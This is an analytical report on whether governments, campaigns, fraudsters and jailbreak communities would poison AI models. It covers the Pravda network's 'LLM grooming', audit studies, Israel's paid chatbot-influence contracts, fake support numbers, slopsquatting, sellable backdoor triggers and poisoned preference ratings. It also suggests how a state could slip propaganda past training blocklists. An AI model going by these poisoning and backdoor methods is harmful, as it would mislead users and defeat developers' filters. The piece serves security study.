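In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. VIGINUM named the group Portal Kombat, but most researchers now call it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. The agency traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, but it is less clear who pays for them.

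The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 sites rather than writing its own. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes the network as well funded, but copying is cheap, so the volume alone doesn't show a large budget.

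The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that the network's main audience was AI systems rather than people. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models absorb or cite it. The main clue is that people seem to ignore the sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), adds that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes it easy to copy in bulk. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape models' answers.

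That is a reasonable inference, but the evidence is circumstantial. Any site owner who wants to appear in Google offers crawlers a directory, and a contractor paid by the article would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads. The network may have started as ordinary search spam and gained a second use when chatbots began searching the web. The evidence doesn't show whether its operators care about training data or only about search results.

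### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It asked ten chatbots about 15 of the claims in three ways each, and Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, puts the total at 450 answers. NewsGuard's three usual prompts are a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wants to spread the claim, so the 33% is not an estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

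Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda sites. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least about 90 did so without linking to the network. Those chatbots could have picked up the claim from Russian state media, social media or their training, so NewsGuard's result doesn't show that Pravda was responsible.

Academics in Britain and Switzerland replied in October with a study that used fewer questions and documented its method more fully. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists the prompts that led chatbots to the network's sites, including some borrowed from NewsGuard. The team put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and repeated each one on several computers because answers vary. According to a summary by the University of Technology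 Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Most of these references appeared in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues think this lack of coverage, which researchers call a data void, explains the references better than deliberate manipulation does.

Thirteen prompts are too few to settle the matter, but several larger studies followed in 2026.

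- The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded. InternetUA (2026) reports that Mistral's model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and gave the foundation as its source.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
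- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied which sources four assistants cited during Latvia's parliamentary election, for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. With 6,000 questions and five models, their nearly 90,000 answers work out at about three per model for each question.

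| Study | Questions about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims the network spread | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Kremlin-linked narratives (13 prompts) | Four chatbots, two cities | 5% repeated disinformation |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outfit | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claims, 52% rebutted them |
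| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids | 128 from each of two models | 70–71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election | 18,263 | 34.6% cited hostile-state sources in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The rates run from 4% to 71%, mostly because the researchers asked about different things and counted different things. If $v_0$ is the share of questions that fall into a data void, the overall rate is

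$$r = v_0\,r_{\text{void}} + (1-v_0)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

If the rate is 70% in the voids, as GDI found, and 3% elsewhere, and one question in twenty falls into a void, the overall rate is a little over 6%. That fits what Greene and Shapiro found, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Nobody has published how often real users ask about topics in the voids, so $v_0$ is unknown.

Greene and Shapiro have by far the best evidence on the general question, and they are right that earlier audits were too small. The rate they found fell further when the questions came from ordinary news, and models that gave the Kremlin's view challenged it more than half the time. But an average can hide the cases a propagandist cares about. GDI points out that an adversary can create a void by inventing an event, since no honest reporter will have written about it yet. This trick is limited because nobody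 asks a chatbot about an invented event unless they have heard of it elsewhere. The propagandist still has to spread the story on social media, and the chatbot then confirms it for people who check.

The Latvian study gives a different reason to doubt Pravda's importance. Only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources went to the network. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the only explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in these citations before the election. They found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election, 20.9% of which cited hostile-state sources. They conclude that the pattern resulted mainly from how the assistants choose sources rather than from a coordinated operation. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely told readers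 that a source belonged to a state.

### Has propaganda reached the weights?

All of those audits could be measuring retrieval. DFRLab looked for evidence about training in Common Crawl, the public web archive. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab is too confident when it says such a concentration "will almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share of pages about a particular Ukrainian village might be much higher, and they could affect answers about that village. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it.

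No one knows whether any model has learned from those pages. DFRLab's test gives a model the first sentence of an article and checks whether it can complete the rest. The test requires a model that has had only its first stage of training, because chat training hides memorized text. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, when Pravda had published little. The test did produce results for older propaganda.

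1. Common Crawl had archived a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, at least 17 times. It made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama reproduced it almost word for word.
2. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had almost 10,000 archived pages from its site Reliable Russian News. Llama couldn't reproduce any of the text DFRLab tried.
3. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that republish state media under other names, built sites that load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. But the same sites also hosted plain press releases, and Llama could recite one about a documentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

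A model that can complete an article about the biolabs story might still reject the story if asked, since it was also trained on many debunkings. The failures are hard to interpret too, because models recite mainly text that appeared many times in their training data. A page that appeared once could have influenced Llama slightly even if Llama can't recite it. The test does show that a state's text can get past a large developer's filters, and that the Glassbridge operators lost most of their chance because of how they designed their websites.

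Developers can easily block a known network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions before training, then filtering the remaining Russian text by topic. The researchers believed nobody had done this before. The network couldn't get around such a list by publishing more articles on the same domains, but it could register new ones.

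### China's state media and the value of censorship

The best evidence that a government has changed models' weights concerns China, though the government may not have been trying to. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers first compared CulturaX, a public training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX (1.64%) matched these articles, 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

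They then trained an existing model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's (50% would mean no change). The slant also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

Researchers can't retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who didn't know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

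The experiment with Llama shows that propaganda in training data can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The model was trained on the propaganda last and in a concentrated dose, while a commercial developer mixes it with trillions of other words and then trains the model to be an assistant. The comparisons of commercial models are more realistic, but Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides state media. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that control of the press has tilted some models' answers. The problem has persisted in better models. When Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the memorisation test, newer models completed state-media phrases considerably more often than the ones in the paper.

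Censorship helps explain why China's ordinary media may have done more than Pravda to change what models say. Poisoning is hardest when a lot of honest text contradicts the false claim. A government that controls its country's press can publish its own version and stop people from writing text that contradicts it. Russia can't suppress English-language reporting on Ukraine in this way. This advantage is mostly limited to a government's own language, although the spillover in the Llama experiment suggests that some of it may extend to other languages.

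Training a model on slanted sources doesn't always slant its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested how freely available models responded to Russian disinformation. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted it least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the questions. A propaganda ministry that judged its effect on models by how much it had published could easily be wrong.

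### Contracts that name AI answers

Israel's work with Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, is the clearest public case of a government paying to influence chatbots. The details are available because American law requires agents of foreign governments to file their contracts. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Parscale registered on 18 September 2025 for a $6 million contract through the end of that year. The money came through Havas, an advertising group that works for the Israeli government.

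Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, quotes the key promise: "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". It was one item among many. The firm also had to

- reach at least 50 million impressions a month (an impression is one showing of a post or advertisement),
- tailor at least 80% of its content to Generation Z,
- use software from the company Market Brew to push favourable stories up search rankings,
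- place its messages with Salem Media Network, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is also an executive,
- deliver a report on American attitudes within 30 days.

The contract did not price the chatbot work separately. Israel judges the firm on "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. A change in sentiment would be hard to attribute to any one of the firm's activities.

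Israel began by paying $1.5 million a month, but its spending then rose sharply. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million for each month from April to October, a total of $31.5 million, all labelled "Digital Advertising". Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million and presents it as money for influencing AI. The advertising payments are about two-thirds of that amount. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the campaign also paid for AI-generated text messages, space in conservative media and approaches to influencers. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traces some of the payments to companies run by Parscale's longtime allies. The chatbot websites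 may have cost a small fraction of the $46.5 million.

Drop Site's word "train" is also misleading, because what Axios describes is generative engine optimization for a country instead of a brand. *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains that Market Brew built a simulated AI platform, tested which kinds of page it picked up, and designed nine websites to match. The Washington Examiner later counted at least 11, with names such as Paxpoint and Fact Signal. Scott Stouffer, who founded Market Brew, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the aim is to make pages easier to retrieve.

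The results so far are mixed. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. But when Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites. Every site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it for Israel. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned this sponsorship when asked for the latest news from Paxpoint, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. These are single tests by journalists, so they show that chatbots can cite the sites but provide very little evidence of how often they do. Parscale's team says it is succeeding but declined to give Axios any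 data.

Israel raised its spending anyway. U.S. Department of Justice records show Clock Tower X filing new material every few days through June and July 2026. In mid-July, Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), citing Time, reported frustration in Jerusalem and quoted the complaint that "Things have only gotten worse". In a Pew survey that Axios cites, 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53% a year earlier. Opinion might have fallen further without the campaign, so this doesn't prove that it failed, but few sellers would triple their spending on such evidence. The increase fits the prediction, drawn from the spam trade, that governments will keep paying for an effect they can't measure.

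A second contractor, the American advertising firm Piro, has a narrower job. It runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that published more than 100 unsigned articles in less than a month. Each headline is a question, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool for *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search*, and the tool classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The site has an llms.txt file to help language models read it, and Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Piro's filings include invoices for $900,000 for research, production and distribution, and $100,000 for two months of work.

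*Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) reports that Piro's own tests found ChatGPT and other models using the articles. Novara Media, which published Midlane's report, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions and found no sign of the articles. The Jerusalem Post then found Perplexity relying heavily on Hanover for an answer about whether Israel's army is the world's most moral. All three findings could be right, because assistants often give different sources when asked the same question again. A client who sees only the contractor's tests can't tell how typical the results are.

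Israel is unlikely to be the only government paying for this kind of work. It appears in these records because it hired American firms that have to disclose the work. A government that used its own staff or a domestic firm would not appear in them.

### Election campaigns

Parties and candidates have the same motive as governments but much less time. A candidate in a November election gains nothing if a model's answers start to favor them the following spring. Campaigns would do better to publish web pages, which can affect answers within hours, and they could hire the same agencies that promote consumer products such as wristbands and skin cream.

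No public record appears to show an American campaign paying to change chatbots' answers in the 2026 midterms. This is only weak evidence that none did, because campaigns must report their spending but can describe it as vaguely as "digital consulting". Parscale's career also shows how easily consultants can use the same skills for domestic and foreign clients.

In 2026, Greene and Shapiro, with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, found ordinary errors when they asked models where, when and how people could vote in particular places. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Someone who wanted to mislead Spanish-speaking voters might therefore find it easier to exploit that weakness with a few web pages than to create a new one by poisoning. Greene and Shapiro are also working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, to measure how often models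 repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives during Taiwan's elections.

### Which cases involve the weights?

| Case | Aim | Effect on retrieval | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably AI systems, by inference | Yes, but small in the largest studies | Pages in Common Crawl, effect untested |
| Clock Tower X | AI answers, by contract | Some citations | None shown |
| Hanover Institute | Probably AI answers, by design | Conflicting tests | None shown |
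| Chinese state media | Human readers, as far as anyone knows | Not tested | Shown in an experiment, likely in commercial models |
| RT | Human readers | Yes, for Russian state media generally | One article memorised |
| Doppelgänger | Human readers | Not tested | None found |

The governments and networks that seem to be targeting AI have been shown to affect what models say only through the material that models retrieve. The strongest effect on weights comes from media that a state produced for its own citizens. No case in the table has proof both that someone intended to alter training and that a model changed.

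Governments will probably keep trying to get their text into training data because it takes almost no extra money or effort. Crawlers already collect their web pages, and state broadcasters publish every day for other reasons. A government that wanted to do more could put its articles in plain HTML, spread them across domains that aren't on any blocklist, and focus on small languages, where there is not as much honest text to compete with them.

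Poisoning preference feedback would take a deliberate decision, and there is no public evidence that any government has made one. A state that already runs fake social media accounts could have the same staff rate chatbot answers about Taiwan or Ukraine. The experiments with ratings suggest that these raters would struggle to teach a model a false fact, but might do better at making it favour something it already says sometimes, such as a gentler description of an invasion. That would suit a government quite well, although the change would take many months to show, and nobody could detect it from a single answer. The developer could still catch it by asking the old and new versions the same political questions in every language the model supports, which is more work than checking English but far less than finding the accounts.

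## Would fraudsters and other criminals gain from a poisoned model?

Fraudsters can turn a changed answer into money faster than a government or a brand can, because one person who trusts a false phone number may lose enough to pay for the whole scheme. If a scheme costs $F$ and takes $m$ from each victim, the criminal makes a profit once the number of victims, $n$, satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{m}$$

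The table gives rough estimates for the most likely schemes. The times run from when the model gives the altered answer, so they don't include the wait for a new version that anyone poisoning the weights would face.

| Scheme | Who pays | How fast the money comes | Victims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page or support number | Bank customers, travellers | Within a day | One or two |
| Malicious software package | The firm that installs it | Days or weeks | One, if it has something worth stealing |
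| Insecure code | The firm that runs it | Unknown, because the criminal still has to find it and break in | One |
| False financial news | People who buy at the inflated price | When the trader sells | Hundreds, within a few days |
| Sale of a backdoor | Another criminal | On sale | One buyer |

### Fake login pages and support numbers

In June 2026 Netcraft, an internet-security company, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that about 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a link to a malicious site. Perplexity returned the most. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page at a misspelled address.

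One answer in 59 is a high rate for questions about bank logins, though Netcraft has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such sites. Tests that define risky sites more broadly give higher rates. The company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 shopping brands and counted knockoff sellers as well as impostors. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of those answers warned the shopper.

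Netcraft attributes the malicious links it found to retrieval. Its 2025 research had mainly found models making up unregistered web addresses. A criminal could buy one and wait for visitors. By 2026 the assistants were instead finding live phishing pages on the web, and Netcraft expects criminals to concentrate on getting such pages into AI answers.

Planted phone numbers work the same way. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described scammers who put false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. When the researchers asked an assistant for Emirates' official reservations number, it gave them the number of a scam call centre. It gave the same number when they asked about booking with British Airways. Aurascape believed this was the first such campaign in the real world, but the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs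 Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) had already recorded victims' losses in August.

Researchers have since found more of this trade, which may also have grown. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including airlines, travel sites and banks. The call centres offer to do what the caller wants, such as cancelling a flight, but charge far more than the official price. Other scammers steal from callers. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes how a man named Rivlin gave his card number to a fake support line and found fraudulent charges the next morning.

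These schemes cost very little. CYJAX's *Engine fault* describes 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, all on a free hosting service. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that criminals in an unrelated advertising fraud paid less than $2.25 for each AI-written page. At that price, the 154 pages would have cost under $350, and the money from overcharging one traveller might cover that.

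Google told the Israeli researchers that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a poor reason to close the report, since a false phone number that appears in one answer out of five still brings in callers.

Poisoning a model's weights would suit this kind of fraud badly even if it were easy to do. Banks get phishing sites taken down and phone companies disconnect scam lines, so a model that memorized a scammer's number in March might be giving people one that no longer works by autumn. A scammer who relies on the model retrieving a web page can change the number on that page the same afternoon.

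### Packages that models invent

Programmers install much of their software as packages, ready-made code that anyone can upload to public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, a criminal can register that name, upload malware under it and wait for somebody to follow the recommendation.

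Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. In the 2024 research that Churilov repeated, commercial models had averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. Churilov did not test the newest models or coding agents that look packages up first, and both may do better.

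Attackers need a model to invent the same package name again for the next user, and models often do. Socket, a company that checks packages for malware, reports that the 2024 researchers reran 500 prompts ten times each and found that 43% of the invented names came back every time. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. These names appeared 2,699 times in 199,840 answers, so each appeared about once in 7,700 answers on average. Not every mention leads to an installation, and outsiders can't register all 104 names, but the odds still look much better than those of spam. Storm's spammers needed 12.5 million emails for one sale. Registering the names is free, and Churilov estimates that finding them would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

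Few people seem to have taken this opportunity. Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later. Churilov could link only one of those to malware but didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, some of which may belong to researchers who registered the names to protect them.

Other evidence suggests that criminals or other people had already taken many of the best names. The models suggested at least 23 packages that had once contained malware and had since been removed, though some were probably traps for people who mistype a real name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small models running on a programmer's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov left out names that already existed, which explains at least part of the difference.

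*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a secondhand account of a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. An engineer's coding agent recommended a package name it had made up, but an attacker had already registered a package under that name and filled it with malicious code. The engineer checked the source, as the firm's rules required, and saw that the package was only a few days old.

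The mistake in these cases comes from the model's weights, but the criminal didn't put it there and changes only the registry. This gives criminals less reason to poison a model. If they have claimed about 1% of the new names that models already produce by mistake, few will work for months to make a model recommend another.

Slopsquatting could still affect the weights by accident. Churilov describes a proposed training method to stop models from inventing packages by checking each name against the registry. If a criminal has already registered an invented name, it passes the check, and training may teach the model to keep recommending it. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning". It would require nothing extra of the criminal, but it depends on developers using this method without also checking whether a package is safe.

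Insecure code is harder to turn into money than a malicious package, which reports back to its owner as soon as somebody installs it. If poisoned ratings taught an assistant to leave out the check that a website is genuine, a criminal would still have to find a company running the code and then intercept its traffic, which is difficult from another country. Any other criminal who could do this would benefit just as much.

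### False financial news

A trader could buy shares, get a model to repeat a false story that raises the price, and sell to the people who believed it. Suppose a trader holds 200,000 shares at $2, and raising the price by 10% takes $300,000 of extra buying. The trader would make at most $40,000. If each victim spends $1,000, the scheme needs 300 victims, and if 2% of the people who see the story buy shares, the model has to repeat it to 15,000 people. These numbers are invented, but they show why this scheme needs to reach far more people than one that uses a false phone number. The victims also have to buy within a few days of each other, before the company denies the story.

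A trader can't arrange this by poisoning the model's weights, because the developer decides when the next version comes out and what goes into it. A story about a takeover this week will be stale by the time that version is released. Retrieval is much closer to what a trader needs, since it brought the fake wristband into an assistant's answers within two hours.

A lasting false claim, such as that a small mining company owns a rich deposit, would be better suited to an attack through the weights. The trader could ask each new version about the company and buy shares only if it gave the false answer, so a failed attempt would waste some labour but cause no trading losses. A suitable company would be hard to find, because few people ask a chatbot about an obscure one, while a famous one has too much accurate coverage to outweigh and too many shares for a few hundred buyers to move the price.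 There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone manipulating a market through a model's weights.

### A backdoor as merchandise

Someone who planted a backdoor could sell the trigger instead of using it. Unlike poisoned ratings, a working backdoor is easy to demonstrate, because the buyer can choose a test and watch the seller type the trigger into the real product.

Selling the trigger would still be difficult. A buyer who sees it can use it without paying or sell it to somebody else. Each extra customer also makes the developer more likely to notice, and the developer could then restore an older checkpoint, which would make the trigger worthless to all of them. The seller would probably do best with one rich customer, such as an intelligence service, but even that customer would need a way to get the trigger into the model's input while the model was working for the victim.

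A seller also has to do all the work of poisoning the model before the first sale. A fraudster could skip that work by selling a trigger that doesn't exist, with a faked recording as proof. Fakes like this will probably go on sale before any real backdoor does.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals poisoning the weights of a deployed model. Netcraft thinks criminals might start poisoning training data in the near to medium term. The absence of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. A developer might mistake a poisoned answer for an ordinary error, and one that discovered the poisoning would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

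### Do criminals really prefer the quick route?

Most of the record suggests that criminals can commit fraud without poisoning a model. *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports nearly 40,000 phishing attacks on American financial firms in six months. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes kits that criminals rent by subscription. The criminal generates a code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page, and the kit then collects the token that opens the victim's account. People with "little to no technical skill" can use these kits. Criminals also exploit the popularity of AI. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes 4,500 emails, nearly all sent to South Africa, that used ChatGPT's name to collect credit card details.

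The largest theft of the year was much slower. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the steps from Binance's own report:

1. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
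2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a job, heard from a supposed project director on a recruitment site. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware onto his work computer.
3. On 20 October the hackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they took over the machines of two wallet engineers.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves payments. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

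The hackers used the AI tool to get from one computer to others. Nothing in Binance's published account suggests that they changed a model's weights. They misused access that the tool already had, and Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

The Binance hackers were willing to work for five months, about as long as a poisoner might wait for a new version of a chatbot. But they could see their progress. In June they knew who worked on the wallets, and in September they knew they controlled a laptop. When Binance shut them out of the first computer, they noticed and looked for another engineer. Someone who plants ratings in a chatbot gets no such signs. Criminals therefore seem to prefer direct routes with visible results, and to accept slow ones when the prize is big enough.

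### One assistant, many firms

A patient group might still choose to poison the model's weights, because programmers at many companies use the same coding assistant. The fake interview compromised one engineer at one exchange, but a poisoned assistant could run an attacker's command at any company that used it.

Criminals could gain a great deal of money from a poisoned model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, leaving about $3.45 billion. A group that thought poisoning gave it one chance in a thousand of a similar haul would value the attempt at roughly $3.5 million. A few hundred ratings and the accounts to send them from would cost far less.

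The same people could instead spend their time on more fake interviews. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt on the same scale, fake interviews worked about once in 58 tries against a company that was watching for them. One success is very weak evidence for a rate, but nobody has even that much evidence for poisoning.

Criminals can also reach many firms without changing a model's weights. In August 2026 researchers found that llms.txt files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed, and they registered package names that the files mentioned. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that coding agents then installed the researchers' packages inside corporate networks. A Fortune 500 company's agent contacted the researchers' server in less than an hour, according to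 The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). A month earlier, another team had used invented names to run its own code through popular assistants. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes how this method could be used to build a botnet. Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but criminals could already copy them.

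Poisoning the weights would make an attack harder to detect and let the criminals choose their victim. A registry can delete a malicious package for everyone at once, and a website can correct its llms.txt file, but a backdoor in the weights leaves no such file to find. If its trigger were an exchange's name in a file path, like the company name in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the assistant would behave normally for everybody else, including most of the people who test it. For a group targeting one particular exchange, this is an advantage over a package that any security company can download and inspect.

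Those experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents on models far smaller than a commercial one, so gaining the advantage takes substantial resources. Ordinary fraudsters have no use for it. A state-backed group of thieves might, because it can pay staff through a year without results and has already spent months on one target. It would probably try poisoning as a sideline while its fake recruiters kept working, and a coding tool that retrains every few hours would be the natural first target.

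## Why would jailbreak communities, pranksters and protesters poison a model?

A state-backed thief can spend months on one target because somebody else pays the bills. People who jailbreak chatbots, play jokes on them or object to them on principle mostly work for nothing. The spam condition, which weighs profit against cost, doesn't describe them, because they want access, amusement, status or the sense of having done something about a technology they dislike. A volunteer will keep going as long as

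$$f + \hat q\,w > c$$

where $f$ is the enjoyment and status that come from taking part, $w$ is how much the volunteer wants the model to change, $\hat q$ is the volunteer's own estimate of the chance that their effort helps, and $c$ is what it costs them in time and money. The true chance of success doesn't appear. Somebody who overestimates it can carry on for years with an attack that does nothing, and somebody who sees no result may give up on one that is working.

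### Jailbreak communities

People swap jailbreaks on forums and chat servers. Some want material that models refuse to produce, while others enjoy the puzzle. Whoever first breaks a new model gets a lot of attention. An ordinary jailbreak does not change the model's weights.

If poisoning weakened a model's refusals, nobody would need a jailbreak. Everyone who uses the model would benefit, including people who had never heard of the jailbreak forum, so few members have much reason to work for it. If the attack needed 500 people to rate answers for several months, a member who did nothing would get the same model as everyone else, and one person's ratings would hardly change the odds of success. Volunteers do sometimes overcome this problem, as Wikipedia's editors have, but those editors can see the finished article. Forum members couldn't prove that their ratings had weakened a model, though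 they can prove that a jailbreak works by posting a screenshot the same evening.

Sharing also shortens the life of a jailbreak. If it is worth $b$ a day to the person using it, its total value to them is

$$b\,T(u)$$

where $T$ is the number of days until the developer fixes it, and $T$ falls as the number of users $u$ rises. Somebody with a private jailbreak can keep $u$ at one. A weakened refusal in the weights makes $u$ as large as the model's whole public, and any tester who asks a plainly harmful question will see it. Developers check refusals before a release much more carefully than they check hotel recommendations. They can also restore an older checkpoint, or put a separate filter in front of the model that the poisoning never touched.

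A small group could avoid some of this by planting a backdoor and keeping the trigger secret. But the group would have to do all the work without the crowd, and any member could leak the trigger. The backdoor might also fail. The jailbreak that Zhang and colleagues planted in pre-training text never worked in the finished assistants.

Nearly everyone in these communities has an easier way to get what they want than poisoning a model. People who want a model that refuses very little can download a freely available one that others have already altered. People who want recognition for their jailbreaks can sometimes get paid for them too. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a test version of Claude's defences and paid four participants a total of $55,000. There doesn't seem to be a public case of a jailbreak community trying to poison a model's weights.

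Ordinary users may do more than jailbreakers to make a model refuse less. Someone who asks an innocent medical question and gets a refusal will probably click thumbs down, and thousands of people do this without any plan, much as they rewarded flattery in 2025. Jailbreakers may even make a model refuse more, because developers use the attempts they catch as examples of what it should refuse.

### What happened to Tay

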